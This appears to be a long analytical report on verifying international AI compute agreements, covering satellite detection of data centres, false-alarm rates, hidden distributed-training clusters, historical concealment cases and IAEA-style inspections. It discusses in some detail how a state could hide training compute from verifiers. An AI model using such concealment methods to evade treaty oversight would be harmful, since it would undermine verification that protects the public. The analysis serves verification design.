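With a limit of 10²⁵, every site in the table could exceed the limit within three days, and Abilene could do so in an afternoon. With a limit of 10²⁴, Abilene would need only 21 minutes. At limits this low, knowing a site's capacity does almost nothing to show that its owner complied with the agreement.

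With a limit of 10²⁷, capacity becomes much more informative, because a site with fewer than about 162,000 H100e could not reach the limit within 90 days. That corresponds to 131 MW at Abilene's ratio but 341 MW at Horinger's, so the verifier still needs to know which chips the site uses. The owner could also extend the run or spread it over several sites, so an agreement would have to add up capacity across sites and over months.

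The 40% is an assumption, and a developer with better software might achieve more. A verifier who wanted to be sure of the limit would use 100%, which multiplies every total in the table by 2.5 and divides the times by the same number. That limit applies only to 8-bit arithmetic. Newer Nvidia chips work faster with 4-bit numbers, so a developer who managed to train a model mostly in that format could exceed it.

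None of these figures shows how a site was used. Pictures of Abilene's chillers would be consistent with a training run of 6.3 × 10²⁷ operations over the 90 days, but also with the site serving users the whole time and training nothing.

The calculation also has to account for the site's growth. Between 20 June and 18 September 2026, by Epoch AI's dates, Horinger had 41,000 H100e for 59 days and 81,000 for the other 31. The average was about 55,000, which limits the largest possible run to 3.4 × 10²⁶ operations. A verifier who had only the September picture would have calculated a limit of 5 × 10²⁶, which is 48% too high.

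## Searching for undeclared and concealed sites

Unlike a verifier watching a declared site, one searching for undeclared sites doesn't know where to point the camera and has no owner's description to check the images against. Analysts have to search a whole country, where most buildings have nothing to do with AI. If they find nothing, the result is hard to interpret, because the country may have no undeclared site or the analysts may have seen one and mistaken it for a factory.

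### How much an open search has found

Epoch AI's database is the best public measure of how much such a search can find. In November 2025 it covered 13 large sites, all in the United States, with about 2.5 million H100e, or roughly 15% of the AI computing capacity delivered to customers worldwide. By mid-September 2026 the share was 44%, across 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. On 3 December Epoch AI estimated the share at 46%, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%.

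The interval is wide because nobody knows the world total, which Epoch AI estimates from chip sales. Sites outside the database therefore hold between 20% and 70% of the capacity. Little of that capacity has to be secret, because Epoch AI leaves out most data centres that opened before 2024 and works mainly on the largest. It acknowledges that the many sites under 100 MW could add up to a lot.

Coverage is also very uneven. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a website that maps Epoch AI's data, notes that only three of the 86 sites were in China and attributes this to what open sources can confirm. The global average is therefore almost useless for verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

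Epoch AI got to 46% by finding sites through company announcements, news reports, social media and other firms' databases, not by searching images of the whole world. The data company Aterio, for example, reported the Goodnight site in Texas. Analysts mostly use images afterwards, to pin down the location and measure the equipment. If they can't find a site in published images, they go back to written sources, and often get the address from a permit.

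Imagery sometimes reveals sites that analysts were not looking for. While searching for one of Meta's buildings in an Ohio business park, the analysts noticed unfamiliar Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby. But the 46% figure mainly measures what a small group can find when most owners are not hiding their sites and many have to file public permits. An intelligence agency could probably find a larger share, though an owner determined to hide its sites could reduce that share.

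### Why most alarms would be false

A more thorough search would have software examine every large building in a country. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a trial of this idea by Joshua Clymer, who built an image classifier for data centres in 2025. The classifier recognised every data centre above 10 MW in the sample but missed four smaller ones, of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10 MW limit rests on this one analysis.

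A searcher also has to know how often the software mistakes something else for a data centre. The share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{\text{targets} \times \text{detection rate}}{\text{targets} \times \text{detection rate} + \text{other buildings} \times \text{false-alarm rate}}$$

Suppose a country has 100,000 large industrial and commercial buildings, ten of them undeclared data centres, and the software detects 95% of those.

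| False-alarm rate | Real sites flagged | Other buildings flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 9.5 | 3,000 | 0.3% |
| 1% | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 9.5 | 100 | 9% |

Even if software correctly dismissed 99% of ordinary buildings, more than 99 out of 100 of its alarms would be false, because there are so many ordinary buildings. The 3% in the first row is realistic for a crude rule that flags every building of up to 18,500 square metres with a cooling tower, since about 3% of American commercial buildings in that size range have one. A better rule would look for towers far too big for the building.

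If analysts searched every building, even a low error rate would produce too many false alarms to investigate. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) draws on a public map with more than 64 million building outlines in the United States. A false-alarm rate of one in a thousand across those buildings would produce about 64,000 false alarms.

*Global Renewables Watch* (2025), a survey of the world's solar and wind farms, had the same problem and used two models in sequence. The first is meant to miss nothing, and the second removes false alarms. If a second model kept 95% of the real data centres and rejected 95% of the false alarms, the candidates in the middle row of the table would fall to about 59, nine of them real. This assumes that the two models' errors are unrelated. Both might well mistake a frozen-food warehouse with a row of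 chillers for a data centre, unless the second model used a different kind of evidence, such as heat or power lines.

Checking the false alarms would be affordable. Sharp pictures of all of the roughly 1,000 candidates in the middle row would cost about $3 million, at ten square kilometres each and $300 per square kilometre, and an analyst could dismiss most of the candidates quickly. Those that still look like data centres are harder to resolve, because many of them will be legitimate data centres. One estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten cite puts the number of data centres above 10 MW worldwide at between 335 and 1,325, and describes this as a likely undercount. The United States also has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines, some as large as 500 MW. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers satellites unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others.

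Infrared imaging may not be enough to identify a concealed data centre either. Wasil and colleagues thought it "particularly promising" for this purpose, and a building that stays at nearly the same temperature day and night is worth examining further. But cold stores, telephone exchanges and some factories also run around the clock.

An agreement could help by requiring members to declare every data centre above a certain power, whether or not it does AI work. Any undeclared building with the same equipment would then need an explanation. But the list would include data centres that run classified government networks, which states would be reluctant to declare, let alone open to inspectors.

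#### Where the signature fades

Smaller sites produce many more false alarms because they need only the kind of cooling ordinary buildings have. The table follows Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis.

| Size of site | Visible cooling | Where else it is found |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e, about 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | Rarely on a building of about 2,000 m², which is all the site needs |
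| 1,000 H100e, about 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and offices |
| 100 H100e, about 0.1 MW | A few ordinary air-conditioning units beside a 12-metre container | 43% of American commercial buildings |

These limits apply to owners who do not try to hide their sites. If an owner does try, Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out a hidden site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100e, although they think the larger one would be difficult to conceal.

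### Gigawatt sites and small clusters

Epoch AI argues that the very largest sites are hard to keep secret. About 3,000 people were working at Abilene in July 2025, for several different organisations, and vetting all of them would be very hard. The cooling equipment is also in plain view. Epoch AI therefore rejects the popular comparison with the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs. (The comparison may be better than it looks. That programme employed more than 100,000 people and kept out of the newspapers, but Soviet spies got inside it.)

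The argument is convincing for a gigawatt site, although nobody has tested it on an owner who wanted to hide one. Scher and Thiergart worry about much smaller sites. They think a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 AI chips, which would draw about 6 MW if they were H100s, as much as 5,500 American homes. With twenty such clusters, the state could use distributed training to train one model on 100,000 chips. They say a government set on breaking an agreement could afford this even if it cost 30% more than training at a single site.

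#### What 5,000 chips need today

The 6 MW figure dates from 2024. The next table recalculates it using the ratios of computing capacity to IT power for newer equipment, including ratios derived from Epoch AI's entries for Huawei's Horinger campus and Google's Omaha site.

| Equipment | IT power for 5,000 H100e | IT power for 20 such clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips, as at Horinger | 10.5 MW | 210 MW |
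| Nvidia H100 servers | 7.3 MW | 145 MW |
| Google chips, as at Omaha in 2026 | 6.0 MW | 119 MW |
| Nvidia GB200 racks | 4.1 MW | 83 MW |
| Google chips, as projected for Omaha in 2028 | 2.2 MW | 44 MW |

How well a state can hide its clusters depends partly on which company's chips it can get. With the best Nvidia racks, each cluster is now well below the size at which Clymer's classifier worked, and by 2028 it could be a fifth of that size. A state that had to rely on Huawei's chips would find hiding much harder, because each cluster would draw slightly more than 10 MW.

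Getting the 100,000 AI chips needed for twenty undeclared clusters might not be the hardest part. Koopmanschap and Barten start from an estimate of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, of which public information links 15.7 million to an owner. They expect that researchers could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for, ten times what the clusters would need.

#### Whether the clusters could work together

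In an ordinary training run, the chips exchange results after every step, which is easy within one building but slow between cities. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), each stored in one byte. Sending a full set over a link of 100 gigabits per second takes 80 seconds, so if a step lasts ten seconds, the chips would spend most of their time waiting. If each site instead worked alone for 100 steps before sharing its changes, the 80-second transfer would happen once every 1,000 seconds of computing and add only 8% to the time. Distributed training relies on this kind of infrequent sharing, but it is unclear how much worse the model becomes when the sites train separately for so long.

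Public results from 2025 and 2026 are encouraging for anyone who wants to train this way, but most are small. In May 2025 the company Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters that it had improved by reinforcement learning on computers scattered around the world. The company started from an existing model, and producing answers for reinforcement learning needs far less communication than training from scratch. In March 2026 the developers of Covenant-72B reported that they had trained a model of 72 billion parameters from scratch over the internet, on about 1.1 trillion tokens (word fragments). By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, that took

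$$6 \times 72 \times 10^{9} \times 1.1 \times 10^{12} \approx 4.8 \times 10^{23}$$

operations, about a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

Volunteers on ordinary internet connections are a poor guide to what a government could do, because a government can lay its own cables. Google had trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centres by 2023, and in November 2025 Microsoft announced that a dedicated network linked its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta so that they could work on the same training job. These companies linked a few enormous sites, not twenty small ones. No public run has yet done what Scher and Thiergart describe at that scale, but the remaining obstacles seem to be cost and engineering. Baker and colleagues also list the growing success of decentralised training as one reason inspections of suspicious sites might miss violations.

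#### Which side is right depends on the limit

At 40% utilisation and with the 30% penalty, 100,000 H100e could deliver about 4.7 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, roughly enough to train another Grok 4, a model from 2025. The most advanced models need far more. Epoch AI projected in late 2025 that the largest training run two years later would take about 2.5 million H100e, which would require 500 hidden clusters. Epoch AI also expected companies to keep training mostly at single sites for those two years, but companies with nothing to hide have no reason to split a run into tiny pieces.

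So a state would find it very hard to keep up with the frontier in secret, but much easier to repeat frontier training runs from a year or two earlier. The twenty clusters would need more than six months to break a ban on runs above 10²⁷ operations. If the limit were 10²⁵, a single cluster of 5,000 H100s could break it in 29 days without any distributed training.

Concealment also gets easier over time. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes twenty clusters now would take about two clusters in two years.

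Splitting a project has one serious disadvantage, which is that the verifier gets many chances to find part of it. If a search has an independent 10% chance of noticing each cluster, the chance of noticing at least one of twenty is

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 88\%$$

If each of twenty clusters has a 2% chance of being found, the chance of finding at least one is 33%. For real clusters these chances are not independent, since a disguise that works once may work twenty times. But if a builder repeats a design, recognising one site gives away all the others, as happened to Germany in the winter of 1943.

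### German rockets and flying bombs

A British pilot first photographed Peenemünde, the German rocket station on the Baltic coast, in May 1942. The pictures showed heavy construction and large circular earthworks, but the interpreters could not explain them and filed the prints. The British looked again largely because of intelligence from human sources. In March 1943 a hidden microphone in Britain recorded one captured German general telling another about large rockets, which supported earlier reports from agents. The RAF then photographed Peenemünde repeatedly, and in June interpreters found rockets lying in the open. Bombers attacked in August.

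The Allies found the launch sites for the V-1, a small pilotless aircraft with an explosive warhead, in a similar way. In the autumn of 1943 a French spy network reported odd building work in northern France, and one of its members got a job at a site and copied the plans. When the RAF photographed the sites, interpreters saw long, narrow buildings with a curve at one end, like a ski lying on its side. They searched for that shape and found nearly a hundred sites within a few months. They did not know what the sites were for until an interpreter, Constance Babington Smith, noticed a tiny aircraft in a picture of Peenemünde, on a ramp like those at the sites.

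Allied bombing made most of these sites useless, so the Germans changed the design. The new sites had no ski-shaped buildings, and crews installed much of the equipment only shortly before firing. Interpreters found the first of them in the spring of 1944 and many more later, but not enough to stop the attack. When the bombardment began that June, every V-1 launched from France came from one of the new sites. The V-2 rocket was even harder to find because its crews fired from roads and woods and then drove away.

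Data centres cannot be driven away, and their owners cannot build them without cooling. The Germans' change of design is the more worrying precedent. Once they knew which features gave their sites away, they needed only a few months to build working sites with fewer of those features. If a verifier publishes a guide to recognising data centres, honest owners can use it to check the verifier's work, but dishonest owners can also learn what to avoid.

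After the raid on Peenemünde, Germany moved rocket production into tunnels under a hill near Nordhausen, in central Germany, where workers assembled more than 5,000 V-2s. Aerial photographs showed tunnel mouths, railway tracks and a camp, so an interpreter could tell that the site was active but not what was happening there or on what scale. Allied intelligence learned about the factory mainly from prisoners. Even after the Allies found it, the factory kept working until shortly before American troops arrived in April 1945.

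Secrecy there depended on terror. About 60,000 prisoners passed through the concentration camps that supplied labor to the factory and its building sites, and around a third of them died. Few governments would go that far, but the case is a reason not to assume that a project with tens of thousands of workers will leak in time to matter.

### Iraq before 1991

After Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began a secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb, which it was able to hide without tunnels. The main method used electromagnets to bend beams of uranium atoms, so that the lighter kind, which a bomb needs, landed apart from the heavier. The United States had used this method in the Second World War and then abandoned it as wasteful, so Western analysts did not expect anyone to revive it.

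The main plant was at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad. Its large buildings were visible to satellites, but analysts missed their purpose because they had none of the signs associated with a nuclear plant. There was no security fence, because Tarmiya lay inside a larger military zone, and no obvious power supply for a process that used so much electricity, because the power came underground from a substation several kilometres away. Iraq was also building a near copy at Ash Sharqat, further north.

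Before the Gulf War, the International Atomic Energy Agency visited Iraq's nuclear centre at Tuwaitha about twice a year, but its job was to check the material Iraq had declared, and Iraq did secret work in other buildings on the same grounds. When the war began in January 1991, the American target list included two nuclear sites. The Gulf War Air Power Survey, which the US Air Force commissioned afterwards, reported that United Nations inspectors eventually found more than twenty.

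After the war an Iraqi defector described the magnets, and satellite images showed Iraqi crews moving large, round pieces of equipment. On 28 June 1991 inspectors photographed lorries taking the equipment away from a military base while Iraqi guards fired over their heads. Nine days later Iraq admitted to the secret programme. The satellites had been good enough all along, but analysts needed somebody to tell them what they were looking at, as they had with the launch sites in France.

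Tarmiya is a closer parallel to an undeclared data centre than any tunnel. Both are large facilities that use a lot of power and occupy ordinary-looking buildings, and an analyst who expects a fixed signature can misjudge either one. Tarmiya, for example, had power even though the expected substation was missing.

The German and Iraqi cases are known in such detail because outsiders later entered the sites. The record leaves out whatever nobody found, as it does for camouflage in the First World War, so it probably makes concealment look harder than it is.

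### Underground, underwater and in disguise

A state could try to hide a data centre underwater. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, examined whether a state could train a large model on 100,000 H100e on the seabed. They conclude that it could supply the power and the cooling, which is easier there than on land. But the site would need 150 to 200 MW, and the first phase of a partly submerged data centre off Shanghai, which opened in May 2026, was running at 2.3 MW.

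Repairs are the main obstacle to hiding AI chips on the seabed. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected problems interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100,000 would be interrupted about every half hour. Many faults need a technician, and nobody can walk into a sealed capsule on the seabed. A state could install many spares and accept delays, but Teague and colleagues judge that this would make sense only for an owner who cared more about secrecy than cost.

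Satellites would probably not see an underwater data centre once it was running. They would have a much better chance during construction and maintenance, because only a few shipyards can make the capsules and perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the power cables. Teague and colleagues therefore consider underwater sites less likely than underground ones or data centres that pass for ordinary industrial buildings.

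An underground site is easier to maintain, and digging one can look like mining or civil engineering. But heat, excavated rock and workers still have to come out somewhere. Governments already use instruments that detect underground construction, and Scher and Thiergart suggest applying them to data centres. Overhead images would mainly show where to point those instruments.

Anyone hiding a site would probably choose a disguised building on the surface, where deliveries and staff attract no attention and the construction looks like any other. But the disguise has to stay consistent for years. A factory that draws 50 MW ought to take in materials and send out goods, so one with a large power line and hardly any lorries would deserve a closer look. Treaty bans on deliberate concealment don't help to find such a site, but they would strengthen a complaint once it was found.

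Baker and colleagues argue that hiding a site of any kind will probably cost the owner more and involve more people than building one openly, and each of those people might reveal it. A state that wanted an underwater site, for instance, might have to hire one of the few companies with experience building them.

If each person who knows the secret has an independent chance of one in a thousand of revealing it within a year, the probability that nobody does is $0.999^{n}$ for $n$ people. That is 74% for 300 people and 5% for 3,000, the number who were working at Abilene. Twenty small clusters with 150 people each also employ 3,000 in total, so in this example splitting up a project may help hide it from cameras but does not make it less likely that someone will reveal it.

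Many of those people would not know the secret. A contractor can install chillers in what the owner calls a cold store without ever seeing a chip. Baker and colleagues also warn that AI may reduce the number of people involved. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini, but AI models are doing a growing share of such work. People would still be needed, however, to construct the building and replace broken parts.

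## Deciding whether a declaration holds

If an owner declares a data centre with 100 megawatts (MW) of IT power and an analyst who has counted the chillers estimates 130 MW, the owner may be hiding 30 MW or the analyst may be wrong. The verifier should decide in advance how large a gap justifies a complaint, because a threshold chosen after the estimate arrives will look as if it was picked to justify a particular verdict.

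### Setting an alarm for a 100 MW site

Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates of IT power to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. A test also needs an assumption about the other 20%. The usual choice for errors that multiply is a log-normal distribution. An estimate is then as likely to be 1.4 times too high as 1.4 times too low, and the logarithm of the error follows a bell curve. The middle 80% of a bell curve lies within 1.28 standard deviations of its centre, so the standard deviation of the logarithm is

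$$\sigma = \frac{\ln 1.4}{1.28} \approx 0.263$$

Only 5% of a bell curve lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above the centre. A verifier who can accept a false alarm at one honest site in twenty would therefore set the alarm at

$$100\ \text{MW} \times e^{1.645 \times 0.263} \approx 154\ \text{MW}$$

The estimate of 130 MW does not reach the threshold. A site correctly declared at 100 MW would produce an estimate at least that high about 16% of the time.

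The table shows how often three possible alarms would go off, depending on the site's true IT power.

| Alarm set at | Honest site, 100 MW | Really 150 MW | Really 200 MW | Really 300 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 MW | 20% | 76% | 96% | over 99% |
| 154 MW | 5% | 46% | 84% | 99% |
| 184 MW | 1% | 22% | 62% | 97% |

With the alarm set at 154 MW, the verifier will probably miss an owner who secretly expands a site by half but catch one who doubles it. The best threshold depends on what follows an alarm. If the verifier only asks the owner a private question, it is acceptable to question one honest owner in five. A public accusation requires a much higher threshold.

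With 50 honest sites and the 5% setting, the verifier should expect two or three false alarms in every round of checks. But several alarms across one owner's sites can be stronger evidence than any single alarm. If ten sites are honest and their errors are independent, three or more alarms will go off only about 1% of the time. If all ten have 150 MW instead of the declared 100 MW, that happens 91% of the time. The errors will not be independent if the owner used the same design at all ten sites, because the analyst will misjudge every site in the same way.

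The log-normal assumption probably makes very large errors look too rare. Epoch AI's first figure for Microsoft's Fairwater building was slightly more than four times its current one, and under this assumption an overestimate that large should happen at about one in 20 million sites. A smooth curve fitted to ordinary errors does not allow for mistaking one kind of cooling equipment for another. Spare cooling on the scale of Google's Omaha site could also set off any of the three alarms at a site that had been declared accurately.

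### Why ten pictures are little better than one

When an estimate is doubtful, buying more pictures helps with errors that change from one picture to the next, such as a miscount caused by shadow or blur. It doesn't correct errors in the model, such as a wrong assumption about how much heat each chiller removes, because the same model is applied to every picture.

Say that miscounting contributes an error of about 10% in each picture and the model contributes the rest. Independent errors add as squares, so with $n$ pictures the standard deviation is

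$$\sigma_n = \sqrt{0.243^2 + \frac{0.10^2}{n}}$$

With ten pictures it falls from 0.263 to 0.245. The verifier can then lower the 5% alarm from 154 to 150 MW, which raises the chance of catching a 150 MW site from 46% to about 50%. A thousand more pictures would lower the alarm by only about another megawatt.

A verifier who mistakenly treated the ten pictures as ten independent estimates would divide 0.263 by the square root of ten and set the alarm at 115 MW. At that threshold, 29% of honest owners would trigger the alarm, not the 5% the verifier expected.

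A second source whose errors are independent of the first's helps much more. If the verifier averages two equally good, independent estimates, the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate falls to 136 MW, and the verifier detects 71% of sites that actually have 150 MW and 98% of those that have 200 MW. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the threshold falls only to 145 MW, and the verifier detects 56% of the 150 MW sites.

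Two analysts who apply Epoch AI's model to pictures from different companies are not independent in this sense, and neither are two companies that quote the same design figure. A grid operator's meter readings would be a better second source because they don't depend on a chiller's specifications.

### What the owner should declare

The owner could reduce the model's error more easily than anyone else, by supplying facts that the analyst otherwise has to guess. An analyst who knew the make and rated capacity of every chiller would not need to assume a typical value. If that brought 80% of estimates within a factor of 1.15, the 5% alarm threshold would fall to 120 MW and catch 98% of sites that really have 150 MW. The 1.15 is only illustrative, because nobody has measured how accurate such estimates would be. Even so, a detailed declaration could plausibly improve the test more than a second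 source would.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has long experience of such declarations. States send it lists of the material at each facility, giving the type, quantity, form and location of each item and any changes since the last list. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) outlines a similar "Hardware Inventory Report" for data centres, which would list chips, servers, memory, networking hardware and cooling systems. The declaration would also have to describe what stands outside the buildings for overhead images to test it.

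| What the owner declares | What images can test | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates and site boundary | Whether the site is there, and whether anything new appears inside the boundary | Whether the owner has another site |
| A plan of each building, with its halls and IT power | The outline of the building, and possibly the halls before the roof closes | Later changes indoors |
| Make, number and rated capacity of cooling units, including spares | The type, number and dimensions of outdoor units | Whether spares are really spare |
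| Ratings of substations, turbines and generators | Their number and approximate size | The ratings themselves, and buried cables |
| Dates of visible milestones | Whether each milestone came on time, to within the gap between pictures | Work inside a finished shell |
| Types and numbers of chips | Whether the site could power and cool them | Whether those chips are there |

The entries also have to agree with one another. For example, 48,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in GB200 racks need about 100 MW of IT power. At a peak PUE of 1.4, the site needs a 140 MW supply. It also needs 60 to 70 chillers of the kind at Colossus 2. An owner who wants to hide half the chips has to understate all these figures, including the number of chillers, which are in plain view.

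Krawec would keep the inventory confidential, as the IAEA does with states' declarations. That makes sense for the chips, but it would be unnecessary for equipment that anyone can photograph. If the owner published the list of outdoor equipment, independent analysts could check it too. Krawec rates the full inventory as hard to achieve for now, because no international body has the power to demand it, and thinks voluntary reporting is more feasible. Companies could start with the outdoor equipment, since publishing that list gives away little.

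### From a question to an inspection

Proposals for AI agreements cover how to detect violations in much more detail than how to respond to them. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection, and Wasil and colleagues leave enforcement to future research. The most useful exception is an appendix in which Baker and colleagues set out increasingly severe responses to ambiguous evidence.

The verifier's mildest response is to ask the owner for clarification. For the site declared at 100 MW, the verifier might ask whenever its estimate passed 125 MW. The owner may reply that a third of the chillers are spares. A good reply includes something the verifier can check, such as the largest number of chillers that will ever run at once. Pictures of the chillers' fans on several hot afternoons could then show whether more chillers were running than the owner had said.

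Baker and colleagues cite arms-control research in favour of a permanent commission of experts to handle such questions. The United States and China have no such commission for AI, but in September they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). This is not a verification agreement, but negotiators could later agree to use a similar channel for questions about declared sites.

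If the answer is unsatisfactory, the verifier can look again, preferably with a different kind of evidence, such as a thermal image or a picture taken at an angle. A second team should also make its own estimate without knowing the declared figure or the first result, because people tend to find the answer they expect. Baker and colleagues point out that closer scrutiny burdens the owner as well as the verifier, which is a reason to keep declarations accurate.

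The next step is to send inspectors, who could start with the rating plates on the chillers rather than the chips. Reading the plates would take a few hours and reveal nothing about what the computers do. If the chillers are indoors, the owner could uncover them for a satellite instead. Inspectors would enter the computer halls only if the outdoor check left a real discrepancy.

An owner might refuse at any of these stages. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could define refusal as a breach in itself and presume that the owner is hiding a more serious one, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. Otherwise, an owner with something to hide would do best to refuse and prolong the dispute.

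For extreme cases, they propose switching off some or all of the computers during the investigation. This would stop a violation at declared sites but could be very expensive for an innocent owner. They also suggest partial penalties to deter a state from committing many small, ambiguous violations that add up to a large one. For example, if ten sites each exceed their declaration by half, the combined excess of 500 MW matters even though each site has at least an even chance of not triggering the 154 MW alarm.

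The dispute over gas turbines at xAI's Colossus site followed some of these steps without a treaty, but it dragged on because the parties disagreed about whether the turbines needed permits at all. Pictures can settle a dispute over numbers quickly if the agreement already sets a limit.

All this takes weeks, which is acceptable for a limit on capacity because construction is slow, but far too long for a low limit on training compute. Stargate Abilene could perform 10²⁵ operations in an afternoon. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* acknowledges a similar worry, that a state with existing chips could break out of an agreement before others had time to react.

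### How the IAEA combines pictures with visits

According to Krawec, the IAEA compares three kinds of information about each state: what the state reports, what the agency's inspectors find, and everything else, including news, trade data and reports from other states. The agency's own satellite image analysts contribute to the comparison. The agency draws a conclusion roughly once a year.

Inspectors start comparing a facility with its declared plans before it opens, partly by visiting during construction, to check for hidden rooms or pipes. The agency calls this design information verification. Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same for data centres, where a hidden room could hold undeclared chips. Satellite images would help inspectors time their visits, because they show when the foundations are exposed and when the roof is nearly complete.

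Once the facility is running, the inspectors work like auditors. They count what is there and compare it with the records. For chips, the sum would be

$$\text{missing} = \text{chips at last count} + \text{deliveries} - \text{removals} - \text{chips counted now}$$

A site that had 48,000 chips, received 6,000 and sent away 1,000 should have 53,000, so if it has 52,500, then 500 are missing. Chips are easier to account for than nuclear material in one respect, because they can be counted exactly, while a plant that handles powders and solutions can measure its stock only approximately. Between visits, the IAEA relies on cameras and on numbered seals that show whether anyone has tampered with them.

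The third stream of information should make it harder for a state to hide a weapons programme from visiting inspectors, as Iraq did before 1991. It includes a database of open sources that software updates twice a day and analysts then correct by hand. Krawec thinks a public version for AI could start soon, because it would not need anyone's permission. Epoch AI's database already does part of this job for large data centres.

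#### Where to send the inspectors

Inspections are the best-tested part of this model but also the scarcest. The nuclear treaty New START, for example, allowed each side 18 a year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of verification methods, rates inspections as deployable now but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring.

Imagine 85 declared data centres, about as many as Epoch AI's database held in September, and the same 18 inspections. One of the sites has twice its declared capacity. If the verifier chooses at random, the chance of inspecting that site within the year is

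$$\frac{18}{85} \approx 21\%$$

If the verifier instead inspects every site whose estimate is at least 25% above its declaration, it will visit about 17 honest sites, and 96% of the time it will also visit the dishonest one. This takes the same number of visits but makes finding the violation more than four times as likely. The estimates are therefore very useful for choosing which sites to visit, even though they are far too weak to support an accusation.

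### What chips, meters and insiders can add

Inspectors can identify the chips at a site, which is impossible from overhead images. They could open a random sample of racks rather than every rack. A 100 MW site with GB200 racks has about 670 of them. If 5% contained undeclared types of chip, a sample of 60 would include at least one such rack about 95% of the time. Wasil and colleagues suggest giving every AI chip a unique identifier, so that inspectors could also check whether a chip belongs at the site.

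Scher and Thiergart would start even earlier, at the factory. They count fewer than 20 plants that matter for AI chip production. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, one company, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all the advanced processors, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory used with them. Inspectors could record each chip at one of these plants and follow it to a declared data centre, where they would count it again and install cameras to make sure it stayed.

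If tracking worked for every new chip, the verifier would have to search for hidden stocks only once, when the agreement began. That search could be the hardest part, because companies have already sold millions of untracked chips. Smuggling is also a problem, particularly if a few thousand chips are enough for a violation.

Electricity meters can measure a site's power use, for which images give only indirect evidence. But a meter measures only the electricity that passes through it, so one on the grid connection at Colossus would have missed the power from the gas turbines. Overhead images could show that a site had a second supply and where another meter was needed. Wasil and colleagues mention a similar cross-check in economics, where researchers have compared China's reported growth with its energy consumption to look for exaggeration.

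An employee can explain what a piece of equipment is for, or reveal a site that nobody has photographed. Wasil and colleagues cite the American programme that rewards people who report securities fraud. In 2016 three informants exposed the misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch, which led to a $415 million settlement, and they received $83 million. A government that is breaking an agreement could stop its employees from contacting a verifier, so Wasil and colleagues also suggest regular in-person interviews. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of Scher and Thiergart's report also lists whistleblower programmes among the methods that could serve many kinds of agreement. The weakness of these programmes is that nobody can predict whether someone who knows about a violation will report it.

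### Where imagery ranks

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals. Six include satellites, seven include on-site inspectors, and seven include a register of chip locations. The proposals differ more over how far images can be relied on than over whether to use them.

Wasil and colleagues consider remote sensing and other national technical means a valuable starting point. These methods work for large infrastructure, in their view, but may fail against deliberate concealment. Harack, Trager and colleagues similarly write in *Verification for International AI Governance* that satellites and other unilateral methods can reveal the broad shape of a state's investment in computing and power, but have limited use for checking what the computers do.

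Baker and colleagues are stricter, classing satellite and aerial images as one of 15 supplements because images alone cannot meet any of their verification goals and an owner can evade them. The label doesn't mean images are unimportant, since the same list includes inspections for hidden sites and the IAEA's design checks. They say that verifying a simple cap on computing capacity requires only declarations of ownership and assurance that nobody has large undeclared clusters. Images are much more relevant to that task, although they still can't complete it alone.

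Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips, partly because small clusters are hard to find. Their preference is convincing for an agreement that gives inspectors access to factories and data centres, because counting chips is far more accurate than estimating their number from chillers. Chip tracking is less useful before such an agreement exists or after a state has expelled the inspectors, while satellites would still work in both cases.

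The Federation of American Scientists recommends imagery as one layer of a wider system, more for confirming construction and visible equipment than for measuring computing capacity. Koopmanschap and Barten describe it more specifically as a first filter for sites above about 10 MW, with other methods then confirming its results. The inspection example supports this use for declared sites, where the filter works well because a false alarm leads to only one unnecessary visit. It would be a poor basis for a final verdict, since at the same setting it would wrongly find one honest owner in five in violation.

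### Proposals and trials in 2026

Recent technical work has concentrated on what happens inside the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording everything that enters or leaves through the data centre's connection to the outside world. The verifier would keep only a timestamped "hash" of the traffic, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. If the verifier later asked, the owner would have to show that the declared work accounts for the recorded traffic. The method could expose undeclared work on a known cluster, but the paper explicitly excludes undeclared computers. A verifier would need other evidence, such as images or chip records, to know that it had connected its equipment to every cluster.

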